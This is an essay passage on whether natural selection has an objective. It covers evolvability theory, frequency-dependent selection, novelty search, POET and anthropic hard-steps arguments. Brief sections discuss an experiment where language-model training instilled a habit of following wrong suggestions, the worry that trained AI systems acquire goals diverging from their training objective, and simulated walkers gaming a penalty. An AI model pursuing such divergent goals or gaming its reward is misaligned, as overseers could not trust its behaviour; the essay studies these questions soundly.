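Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law only classifies algorithms, without showing which evolutionary mechanism could carry them out. Grimmer starts instead with an asexual population that has random mutations and follows a small part of it whose genes vary in a bell curve. The mean of this part climbs the gradient of log fitness, and its variance $\sigma^2$ acts as the learning rate. Mutation adds $\mu^2$ to the variance each generation. To keep the variance small, the modeller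 follows a randomly chosen fraction of the descendants, which shifts the mean by a random amount with variance:

$$w^2=\mu^2-(\sigma^2_{\text{new}}-\sigma^2_{\text{old}})$$

If $\mu^2$ is 0.0001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.009, the noise must have a variance of 0.0011. The learning rate can't rise by more than 0.0001 per generation, because mutation adds only that much variation.

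With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving lineage, as long as the steps are small compared with the curvature of the landscape. Adam also needs a change to its momentum. Grimmer shows that the modified Adam efficiently climbs a narrow, curving ridge in a standard test problem, where simple noisy gradient ascent mostly wanders at random.

This result is stronger than a shared formula because Grimmer derives the optimiser from assumptions about reproduction. But ordinary training does not add Grimmer's noise, and the lineage is a device for keeping track of a larger population. The result shows that a gradient optimiser can simulate evolution, not that every network in training is evolving. Grimmer also assumes that fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population, which excludes the populations for which an objective is hardest to define.

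### What can evolve in a feasible time

A process can improve reliably and still take far too long. In 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of what evolution can achieve with realistic resources. The theory treats an organism as a rule that gives a yes-or-no response to conditions in its surroundings, and the environment determines an ideal rule. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes how, in this theory, mutation randomly produces nearby rules and selection depends on a rule's performance, meaning how well its responses match the ideal ones on average. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if populations can get close to any rule in the class using numbers of individuals and generations that grow only polynomially with the number of conditions, for example as its square or cube.

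According to *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), Valiant proved that "monotone conjunctions" are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. These are rules such as "respond only if both sugar and warmth are present". Under this rule, an organism that always responds is right 25% of the time, one that responds whenever there is sugar is right 75% of the time, and one that checks for both is always right. Each step improves performance, so selection can find the rule gradually. Rules that join conditions with "or" are also evolvable under this condition.

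Valiant also proved that parity rules, such as "respond if an odd number of these seven conditions hold", are not evolvable. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all cases, so a rule that has six of the seven conditions right does no better than one that has none right. With 50 possible conditions there are about $10^{15}$ parity rules, and all but the correct one perform equally well, so performance can't guide the search.

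Valiant's framework treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. A class of rules is evolvable exactly when a learner could master it using only the correlations between candidate rules and the ideal one, without seeing individual examples. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) states that a class that is not learnable can't be evolvable. The comparison with machine learning therefore has some content, because it rules out some classes. But the theory assumes an ideal rule from the start, so it can't be used to establish whether real evolution has an objective. The negative results also apply to whole classes, and a particular rule from a non-evolvable class, such as a parity rule, could still evolve by luck or by some other route.

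### Rock, paper, scissors

In a hypothetical population of three types, Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. Individuals meet at random, and each meeting adds as much to the winner's growth rate as it takes from the loser's. Rock's growth rate is then Scissors' share of the population minus Paper's share, and the other two follow the same pattern.

Suppose the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors are 50%, 30% and 20%. Their growth rates are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the mean is $0.5(-0.1)+0.3(0.3)+0.2(-0.2)=0$. Paper spreads because Rock is common. Once Paper is common, Scissors spreads, then Rock, then Paper again. The mean is zero at every stage, since every gain has a matching loss.

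Fisher's theorem still holds in the narrow sense. The variance in fitness, 0.04, is the first sum in Baez's formula. The second sum is −0.04, because every type that spreads makes the surroundings worse for itself. In continuous time, the product of the three shares never changes, so the population goes round the same loop forever. With separate generations and a baseline of one offspring each, the loop gets wider, but mean fitness stays constant.

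*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) states that pure selection is a form of gradient ascent when all the types' fitnesses come from a single function, called a potential. This population doesn't meet that condition, because it returns to its starting point and so can't have been increasing a potential the whole way.

Mean fitness can also fall. In an example from *The purpose of adaptation*, every individual does better by behaving selfishly, so selfishness spreads until everyone is worse off than before. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* adds that recombination among several genes can lower mean fitness.

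These are serious counterexamples to the claim that selection always has an objective. They aren't rare, because animals compete for mates and food, and parasites adapt to their hosts, as they did in *Tierra*. However, a population that cycles might still be learning. Players who use multiplicative weights against one another in rock-paper-scissors can also cycle. They have no fixed target, but they are using a learning rule.

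### Mutation, chance and changing surroundings

Even where each type has a constant fitness, mutation can stop a population from settling at the highest point. Harris models hills of different heights and widths, with mutation scattering offspring around their parents. In an example with ten traits, a narrow hill has a peak fitness of 2 and a hill ten times as wide has a peak of 1.5. If the typical mutation in each trait is about a third of the narrow hill's width, Harris's formula gives long-run growth factors of 0.41 per generation on the narrow hill and 1.28 on the wide one, because too many offspring fall off the narrow hill. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. The population still maximises the growth rate of a whole group of related types, but this differs from the fitness of the best type.

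Chance matters most when a type is rare. If offspring numbers follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts, a single mutant that leaves 1.1 offspring on average has about an 82% chance that its line will die out. Random changes in how common each type is are called genetic drift. Iacovacci objects that the Bayesian analogy ignores drift and other non-adaptive forces, which shape most evolutionary change at the molecular level. Drift alone doesn't rule out treating selection as optimisation, since engineers also train neural networks with plenty of noise. But because of drift, a feature's existence is weak evidence that selection favoured it.

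In a changing environment, the type with the most offspring on average can still lose. Suppose one type leaves 2 offspring in good years and 0.4 in bad ones, while its rival always leaves 1. If good and bad years alternate, the first type averages 1.2 offspring a year but shrinks to 80% of its size every two years, because $2\times0.4=0.8$. The long-run winner is the type with the highest average logarithm of fitness, and lineages in Grimmer's model climb the same quantity. In that model, each generation's new environment plays the same role as a new batch of examples in training a network. The comparison works well if environments vary around a stable pattern, but if the pattern itself changes, the objective changes too.

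### Whether selection maximises anything

The forum post *Evolution is an observation, not a process* challenges readers to name what evolution optimises. Humans number 8 billion, chickens over 30 billion and ants about 20 quadrillion, yet it seems odd to call ants the winners. One commenter replies that evolution has no single permanent objective but does optimise a slowly changing one. This is a better answer than counting animals, because fitness compares members of a population with their rivals. The number of chickens therefore doesn't show whether human evolution optimised anything. But the reply only covers objectives that change slowly, and in rock-paper-scissors competition the objective changes as fast as the population does.

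Biologists have had a more technical version of this dispute. Many who study animal behaviour assume that animals act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts the offspring an individual has without help from others, plus the extra offspring it enables relatives to have, which count for less the more distant the relative. In his "Formal Darwinism" project, Alan Grafen tries to justify this assumption by proving links between the Price equation and the mathematics of an individual choosing the best available strategy.

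Sarkar objects in *Formal Darwinism* that when fitness depends on the frequencies of types, selection typically does not maximise mean fitness, and finds it implausible that selection maximises anything closely related. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* that neither the modern reading of Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant maximisation principle. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under particular conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

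Grafen's side has since moved some way towards this. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that maximisation is technically difficult to prove in a fully general model. They adopt Birch's suggestion that inclusive fitness is useful as an organising framework, and argue that research on social behaviour would be more or less impossible without it. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in Grafen's project, proves a Price equation and a fundamental theorem under broad conditions but leaves out explicit maximisation results.

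According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, selection can lead individuals to maximise a quantity only if they fully control it and selection favours genes that increase it. A popular version of inclusive fitness, which counts all of an animal's own offspring plus those it helps relatives to raise, meets neither condition. It includes offspring that exist only because of someone else's help, and counts them again for the helper.

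Birch's position fits the mathematics best. Selection has an objective in the same sense as gradient descent does when fitnesses are stable, inheritance is accurate and populations are large. So an argument that treats evolution as an optimiser should give some reason to think these conditions roughly held for the trait in question. It seems reasonable to think they held for the focus of an eye, but this is much less obvious for human intelligence if its main use was outwitting other humans.

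### What people want

Selection can reliably increase something that the organisms it produces don't care about. The Price equation implies that a heritable desire spreads if it goes along with having more children, whatever the desire is for. For most of human history, people who wanted sex tended to have children, so the desire could spread without anyone wanting to leave as many descendants as possible. With contraception, many people happily have sex while having few children or none. Any heritable trait that leads people to have more children despite contraception will tend to spread, but that takes generations.

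Selective breeding has side effects too. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, looked for the same effect by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. They rewarded only correct answers, but each question came with a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests if the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. The Price equation, applied to the model's answers after each update, matched the total change in this habit to within 0.033, on a scale where always following the suggestion scores about 1.

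Many AI safety researchers see contraception as a warning. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction over an enormous number of generations, yet people don't want reproduction above all else. Training an AI system on an objective may likewise give it a different goal that only matched the objective during training. Critics reply that selection changed genes, which only influence what a brain learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes the trained network directly. Engineers can also choose the training data, test a system in new situations and retrain it, and critics argue that evolution did nothing comparable before contraception appeared. The arithmetic experiment partly supports both sides. A correct reward still produced a bad habit, but the experimenters could measure the habit as it developed, and less reliable suggestions prevented it.

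## The case that open-ended evolution depends on having no fixed goal

Some computer scientists think evolution has produced so much partly because it has no final goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that a search often fails to reach an ambitious goal when it rewards progress towards it, and can succeed when it ignores the goal. If this is right, scoring programs on how intelligent they seem would be a poor way to evolve an intelligent one. Evolution's success on Earth would then offer little encouragement to engineers who rely on fixed scores.

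### Deception

Suppose the exit from a maze lies 10 metres north of a robot's starting point. A corridor runs north for 9 metres and ends at a wall, while the only route out begins by going 5 metres south. An evolutionary algorithm scores each robot by its straight-line distance from the exit when its time runs out. A robot stuck in the dead end is 1 metre away, and a robot that has gone 5 metres south along the route out is 15 metres away. The algorithm therefore breeds from the first robot and discards the second, whose descendants would have had a better chance of getting out.

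Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escaping requires pushing them together first. The score doesn't reward the intermediate steps needed to reach the goal, because they don't look like progress.

Measuring distance along the corridors would fix the score for this particular maze, because every step of the real route would then count as an improvement. But the programmer would have to know the route already. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less its score reveals about which way to go. For example, if someone had scored the microbes of three billion years ago on arithmetic, all of them would have scored zero, which would have given no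 guidance about which ones to breed.

There is some direct evidence that the steps leading to a useful result can look unrelated to it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier program, the Innovation Engine, that evolved pictures which an image-recognition network would confidently label as particular kinds of object. The program kept the best picture for each label and tested mutated copies of it against every label. The line of descent to a good picture often passed through seemingly unrelated labels, and the search needed these intermediate steps.

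### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for doing something new. It works as follows:

1. The programmer chooses a behaviour description, such as the place where a robot ends up.
2. The computer tests each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours, where the programmer chooses $k$.
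4. Candidates with high novelty scores reproduce, with mutations. Any candidate whose score passes a threshold also enters the archive.

If $x$ is the new behaviour and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are its nearest neighbours, the score is:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

For example, suppose four robots in a straight corridor have stopped 1, 2, 2 and 3 metres from the start, and $k$ is 3. A new robot that stops at 2 metres has neighbours at distances of 0, 0 and 1, so it scores 0.33. One that stops at 9 metres has neighbours at distances of 6, 7 and 7, so it scores 6.67. If many later robots also reach 9 metres, stopping there will no longer earn a high score. The archive lowers the scores of robots that return to places the population has already explored.

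There are far fewer behaviours than designs, because a great many different neural networks make a robot stop in the same place, so searching for new behaviours does not mean trying every possible design. Simple behaviours also run out. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and after that it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in two mazes with misleading dead ends. A small neural network steered the robot, and the NEAT algorithm evolved the network, starting with simple versions and adding connections. They changed only the score used to choose parents. They described each robot's behaviour by its final position. The computer also checked whether each robot had reached the exit, but this check only determined when to stop.

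| Score used to choose parents | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average trials needed | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random numbers | 21 of 40 | Not given | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting networks by their closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting them by random numbers. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, so a general lack of variety can't fully explain this result.

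The mazes were deceptive by design, so a second experiment, on walking, is a better test. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could, and distance is a standard score for this problem. For novelty search, the behaviour description was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for those from the distance score. The single best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the single best from the distance score covered 6.8. More than 40% of the runs with the distance score settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, which suggests that they found a good way to lurch forward and couldn't improve on it without first getting worse.

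These results show that a sensible-looking score can be worse than no goal at all, but not that it usually is. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". It doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with closeness to the exit found more exact ones.

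### Which differences count

Novelty search can also fail when there is too much open space to explore. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander outside it. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and search using the closeness score in 2 of 100, a difference that is not significant. A robot could now get a high novelty score by stopping at a new spot in the open, without learning anything about getting round walls.

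A long behaviour description did not cause the same trouble. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, giving 400 numbers, and performance did not drop significantly. So the trouble seems to come more from an unlimited supply of easy, pointless differences than from the number of measurements.

Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description cannot distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the real route if both are equally far from the exit. A coarse grid did much less harm. With the maze divided into 16 squares, and so only 16 distinguishable behaviours, the search still found the exit, though it took about three times as long. The grid merged only robots that were near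 each other, so it kept most of the stepping stones separate.

The programmer no longer has to know the route, but does have to decide which differences count. That is easy when the problem is to reach a location. It would be much harder if the aim were to evolve a mind, because nobody has a short list of measurements that separates an important new way of thinking from a trivial one.

### Reproduction as a pass mark

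Living things can also differ in endless trivial ways, yet evolution has produced more than trivial variations. Lehman and Stanley argue that this is because every lineage has to keep reproducing. They suggest viewing natural evolution partly as a passive search for novelty with a minimal criterion, a condition that organisms must meet to reproduce but gain nothing by exceeding. Oaks, bacteria and people all meet it in very different ways. A lineage that finds a new way to live may also escape its competitors, so novelty can be an advantage even though nothing measures it.

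This view could also explain how life became more complex. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began near the lowest complexity at which a cell can reproduce. Random change could not take lineages much below that level but could take some above it, so the maximum complexity rose without selection favouring complexity. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this is controversial in biology, and that there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty.

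One objection is that natural selection does reward exceeding the minimum. A slightly fitter type takes over a large population even though its rivals can also reproduce. A pass mark, taken literally, leaves out the differences in fitness that define natural selection. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, accept that the idea need not replace the usual view based on fitness. They offer it as another view of the same process that draws attention to the many ways of passing.

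The idea is also useful in engineering. Lehman and Stanley proposed that, in the maze without outer walls, a robot's novelty should count only if the robot stayed inside the maze. This restricts the search to relevant behaviours, but the programmer has again supplied some knowledge of what is relevant.

### Pressures that nobody wrote

A system with a pass mark still needs a source of new challenges. Thomas Ray, who built *Tierra*, thought they should come from the organisms. He argued that if organisms don't copy themselves, the programmer has to decide in advance how selection works. Freely evolving creatures, he said, would instead exploit one another and so create "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of".

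In *Tierra*, for example, parasites evolved, as did hosts that resisted them, though Ray wrote no rule that rewarded either. Taylor explains in *Creativity in Evolution* that an individual's fitness in such systems depends on which others are competing for the same memory or processor time, so each adaptation can change which traits help the others.

Taylor doubts that removing the fitness function is enough. The parasites appeared because *Tierra*'s language made it very easy for one program to find and run another's code. Taylor describes most innovations in such systems as "more-of-the-same"; a more radical one would be a new sense or a new way of affecting the surroundings. Taylor also reports Thomas Miconi's argument that the programmer always has to design some part of reproduction, even when organisms copy themselves. Ray's argument still partly holds, since a programmer can't reward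 a way of life that nobody has imagined, but the organisms can only create selection pressures that the world's rules allow.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, try to state what else a world needs. They propose four conditions, and leave open whether these are sufficient:

- Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they reproduce, and the first individual must already meet it.
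- New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
- The size and complexity of their bodies must have no limit in principle.

They built an artificial world called Chromaria to test these conditions. Its creatures are coloured shapes that move around and try to plant themselves. A creature can reproduce if its colours are close enough to those of the ground where it plants itself. At first, only the coloured border of the world offers suitable places. But successful creatures stay where they planted themselves, so their bodies provide new colours for later creatures to match. Parents take turns to reproduce, and no creature gets extra offspring for matching especially well.

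Soros and Stanley removed the second condition by making the creatures unable to see each other. They ran two versions of the world, five times with the condition and five times without it, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread into new places and colours in every run with the condition and in none without it. The average variance in the creatures' positions was 1,273 with the condition and 380 without it in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other. The result supports the second condition, but it isn't very surprising, because creatures that can't see each other have only the original scenery to match.

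Soros and colleagues later varied how closely the colours had to match. During 350,000 reproductions, populations that needed a 95% match filled 51 of 216 possible colour groups. At 87.5% they filled about 179, and at 75% all 216. With no criterion, the population also filled every group, but it eventually lost the ability to plant and the world stopped changing. Soros and colleagues take this as strong support for the claim that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion.

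That conclusion is too strong. When every creature reproduces regardless of what it does, there is no selection for planting, so harmful mutations accumulate. The experiment shows that some selection is necessary, which a fitness function could also provide. Selection was also at work in the runs with a criterion, because the pass mark removed the reward for an especially good match but not the differences in fitness. If 80% of one lineage's offspring plant successfully and only 40% of another's do, the first gains twice as many new parents for the same number of births. The rate of successful planting roughly doubled in these runs.

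### Inventing the problems along with the solutions

Engineers have tried to get the same effect by evolving problems and solvers together. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), mazes and the neural networks that navigate them evolve in two linked populations. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes with successful navigators, without any behaviour description or archive. However, Wang and colleagues point out that selection doesn't favour networks that get better at a maze they can already solve, and that the algorithm discards a maze that is slightly too hard even if a little more training would let a network solve it.

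Wang and colleagues' POET algorithm adds that practice. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. When a walker does well on its course, POET makes altered copies of the course with features such as gaps, stumps and rougher ground. It keeps a copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel courses. Each walker then trains on its own course. From time to time, POET tries the walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

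Without these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved this walker back to the flat course, it replaced the croucher and went on to score 349. The croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

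Wang and colleagues also tried to solve some of POET's courses directly. A walker needed a score of 230 to succeed, but the best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on a course with gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues then tried a planned series of courses that became steadily harder and closer to the target, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest category of target but failed for the two harder ones.

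This comparison favours POET, because the targets were all courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a problem chosen in advance. The results still support the idea that useful stepping stones are hard to plan, since a series of courses designed to lead directly to the target did not include them.

POET also has goals, since every walker trains to maximise a reward that a programmer wrote, mostly for moving forward. Only the collection of courses has no fixed target. The programmer also chose the kinds of obstacle in the original version, and in *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) expected innovation in that version to end gradually as it ran out of new courses.

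"Enhanced POET" replaced the obstacle settings with neural networks that generate more varied landscapes. To decide whether a course is new, it ranks all past and present walkers on each course and compares the rankings. If three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on both flat ground and a gentle slope, the two courses count as the same. If stumps change the order to C, A, B because C lifts its legs high, the stumps count as something new. The method uses no measurements of the terrain, which is a good answer to the complaint that the designer chooses the description. But the rankings still depend on the reward that the programmer wrote.

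### What "objective" means in this dispute

Novelty is an objective if the word means any quantity that a search is set up to increase. Lehman and Stanley say that their method "explicitly maximizes novelty" and also that it has no explicit objective. These statements are consistent only if "objective" means a particular result chosen in advance. Similarly, one can call reproduction the objective of natural selection, but this doesn't specify whether the result should be an oak or a bacterium. The designers of artificial systems made choices in every case, whether or not they call them objectives.

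| System | What earns reproduction or a place | What the designer still chose |
|---|---|---|
| Maze search with a goal | Ending near the exit | The exit and the measure of distance |
| Novelty search | Ending far from where others ended | The behaviour description |
| *Tierra* | Copying oneself before removal | The programming language and the removal rule |
| Chromaria | Planting on matching colours | The matching rule and its strictness |
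| Original POET | For walkers, the highest reward; for courses, suitable difficulty and novelty | The reward and the kinds of obstacle |

Experiments can test whether rewarding resemblance to a chosen result helps or hinders a search with a given amount of computation, and the answer depends on the problem. It hinders the search in the hard maze but helps with Dawkins's combination lock, where a score that counts correct letters leads straight to the phrase. Novelty search would reward almost all of the roughly $3\times10^{32}$ wrong phrases equally.

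The training of language models is also evidence against a sweeping version of Lehman and Stanley's claim. Gradient descent on a single fixed loss for next-word prediction produced abilities that nobody had specified. This result is compatible with a narrower version, because the loss does not measure resemblance to a mind, almost any model can improve on it slightly, and human text supplies many of the stepping stones. But the result shows that a fixed score can lead to a wide range of abilities if it rewards small improvements most of the way.

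A single goal that can be fully achieved limits evolution, because once a population reaches the highest possible score, selection no longer favours further change. But POET's reward rule stayed the same, and its walkers kept acquiring new skills while the courses kept changing. This suggests that changing the problems matters more than changing the scoring rule. Removing the goal is not sufficient either, since *Tierra* had none and its runs still stalled.

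A more direct test would be to run Chromaria with the same creatures and the same changing scenery, but give more offspring to those whose colours match best. If those populations stagnated while the ones with a pass mark kept diversifying, that would be good evidence that rewarding the best, and not just having a fixed environment, limits evolution. Neither of the Chromaria experiments made that comparison.

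## Whether evolution's success on Earth was luck

Evolution's success may have depended on having no goal, but it may also have depended on luck. Both versions of Shulman and Bostrom's argument depend on the premise that human-level intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. Evolution did produce it on Earth, the one planet whose history we know well, but this may not support the premise much, because nobody would be around to study the failure if evolution had failed here.

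### What every civilisation would find

Shulman and Bostrom compare the non-hard case, where most planets with life develop intelligence, with "Hard Intelligence", where workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever develops one. In either case, every civilisation that evolves will learn that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that occurs because observers can exist only where conditions allowed them to.

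The bias doesn't affect every trait. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. Observers could live on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. If it starts out equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. But every planet with observers has intelligence by definition, however hard it is to evolve, so finding intelligence on Earth doesn't change the odds.

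The objection challenges the claim that intelligence evolves easily, but not Moravec's existence proof, since even one lucky success shows that intelligence can evolve. If only one in a million Earth-like planets produces intelligence, a programmer who faithfully reran Earth's history should expect to need about a million runs.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether we can infer so little from our existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as someone picked at random from a group called your reference class, which might be "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

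Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is 10 or lower.

With SSA alone, waking up is not evidence about the coin, because everyone wakes up in a room either way. A low room number is evidence for heads, because a random person has one with probability 1 after heads and 10/1,000, or 1/100, after tails. The probability of heads is therefore $1/(1+1/100)=100/101$.

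Under SIA, waking up makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The low room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so the two factors cancel.

| | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads after seeing a low room number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Waking up corresponds to finding that we evolved. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, this finding doesn't favour easy intelligence over hard, provided the universe is large enough for such beings to evolve either way. SIA favours easy intelligence by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepts SIA should still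 bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it's false.

SIA favours intelligence that takes billions of years to evolve but does so fairly reliably, rather than intelligence that evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens.

This would rescue the evolutionary argument, but SIA has serious drawbacks. Anyone who accepts it and gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would undermine any other scientific result that implied fewer observers.

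SSA's own problem is how to choose the reference class. If it includes only people who have seen a low room number, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 throughout. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to avoid both problems. They multiply the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person from all observers. A population 100 times as large makes the person's existence 100 times as likely and the pick 100 times less likely, so population size cancels out. The method agrees with SSA about the coin, and Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question.

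Someone who reasons with SIA can decide whether evolution's success was luck using almost no biological evidence, which is a good reason not to rest the evolutionary argument on SIA alone. Evidence that should also persuade someone who reasons with SSA is more useful.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they need not find that other animals did. Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar traits, therefore still counts as evidence despite this selection effect.

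The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Our lineage separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

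These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain. But all these animals inherited something from the worm. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, yet they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the worm may similarly have made both octopus and human intelligence possible. That feature could have been a fluke, and so could the nervous system itself, which they describe as having evolved only once. These animals also all evolved on the same planet, so we can't learn from convergence whether that planet was unusually suitable.

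Animal brains might also use designs that can't be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare such designs to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. This leaves Shulman with three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves easily from a worm, there is a hard step between crows and people, or the worm's brain design happened to be easy to extend.

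The lack of a second species at our level is fairly weak evidence for a hard step. People now dominate the niche for tool users and have driven many species to extinction, so the first species to get there may usually prevent a second. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals extinct. They also cite a comparative study that found some precursor in other species for every higher mental ability in humans. That makes a gradual path more plausible, though the combination of small differences in several abilities could still be rare.

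### How hard steps would be spaced

The timing of events in Earth's history provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the Sun lasts, although the two processes seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to be on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that it usually takes far longer. In that case most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do often produce it late in their star's life.

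Carter explained the long wait by hard steps, which are necessary events whose expected waiting times far exceed the time available. Suppose there are $n$ of them, each possible only after the one before, and that step $i$ has a small constant chance $\lambda_i$ per year. The probability of completing them all by time $t$ is approximately:

$$P(t)\approx\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,t^n}{n!}$$

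Each step contributes a factor $\lambda_i t$, and the division by $n!$ is there because only one order is allowed. Now consider only the planets that complete every step within the habitable window $T$. The share of them that had finished by time $t$ is $P(t)/P(T)=(t/T)^n$, so the average finishing time is:

$$\int_0^T t\,\frac{n\,t^{n-1}}{T^n}\,dt=\frac{nT}{n+1}$$

This leaves $T/(n+1)$ before the window closes. The earlier steps are spaced by the same average amount.

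The chances $\lambda_i$ have cancelled, so we can't infer from the timing how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that would normally take a million years takes 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, about as long as one that would normally take ten hours.

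For Earth, we can start the window when the oceans formed, about 4.4 billion years ago, and assume that the brightening Sun will end habitability in 1.1 billion years, so $T$ is 5.5 billion years. With four hard steps, the last should come on average at $4\times5.5/5=4.4$ billion years, which is now. More generally, the best-fitting number of steps is the time used divided by the time left. Carter originally assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years, and so proposed only one or two hard steps. Using the shorter estimate, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) raised the likely number to between four and eight.

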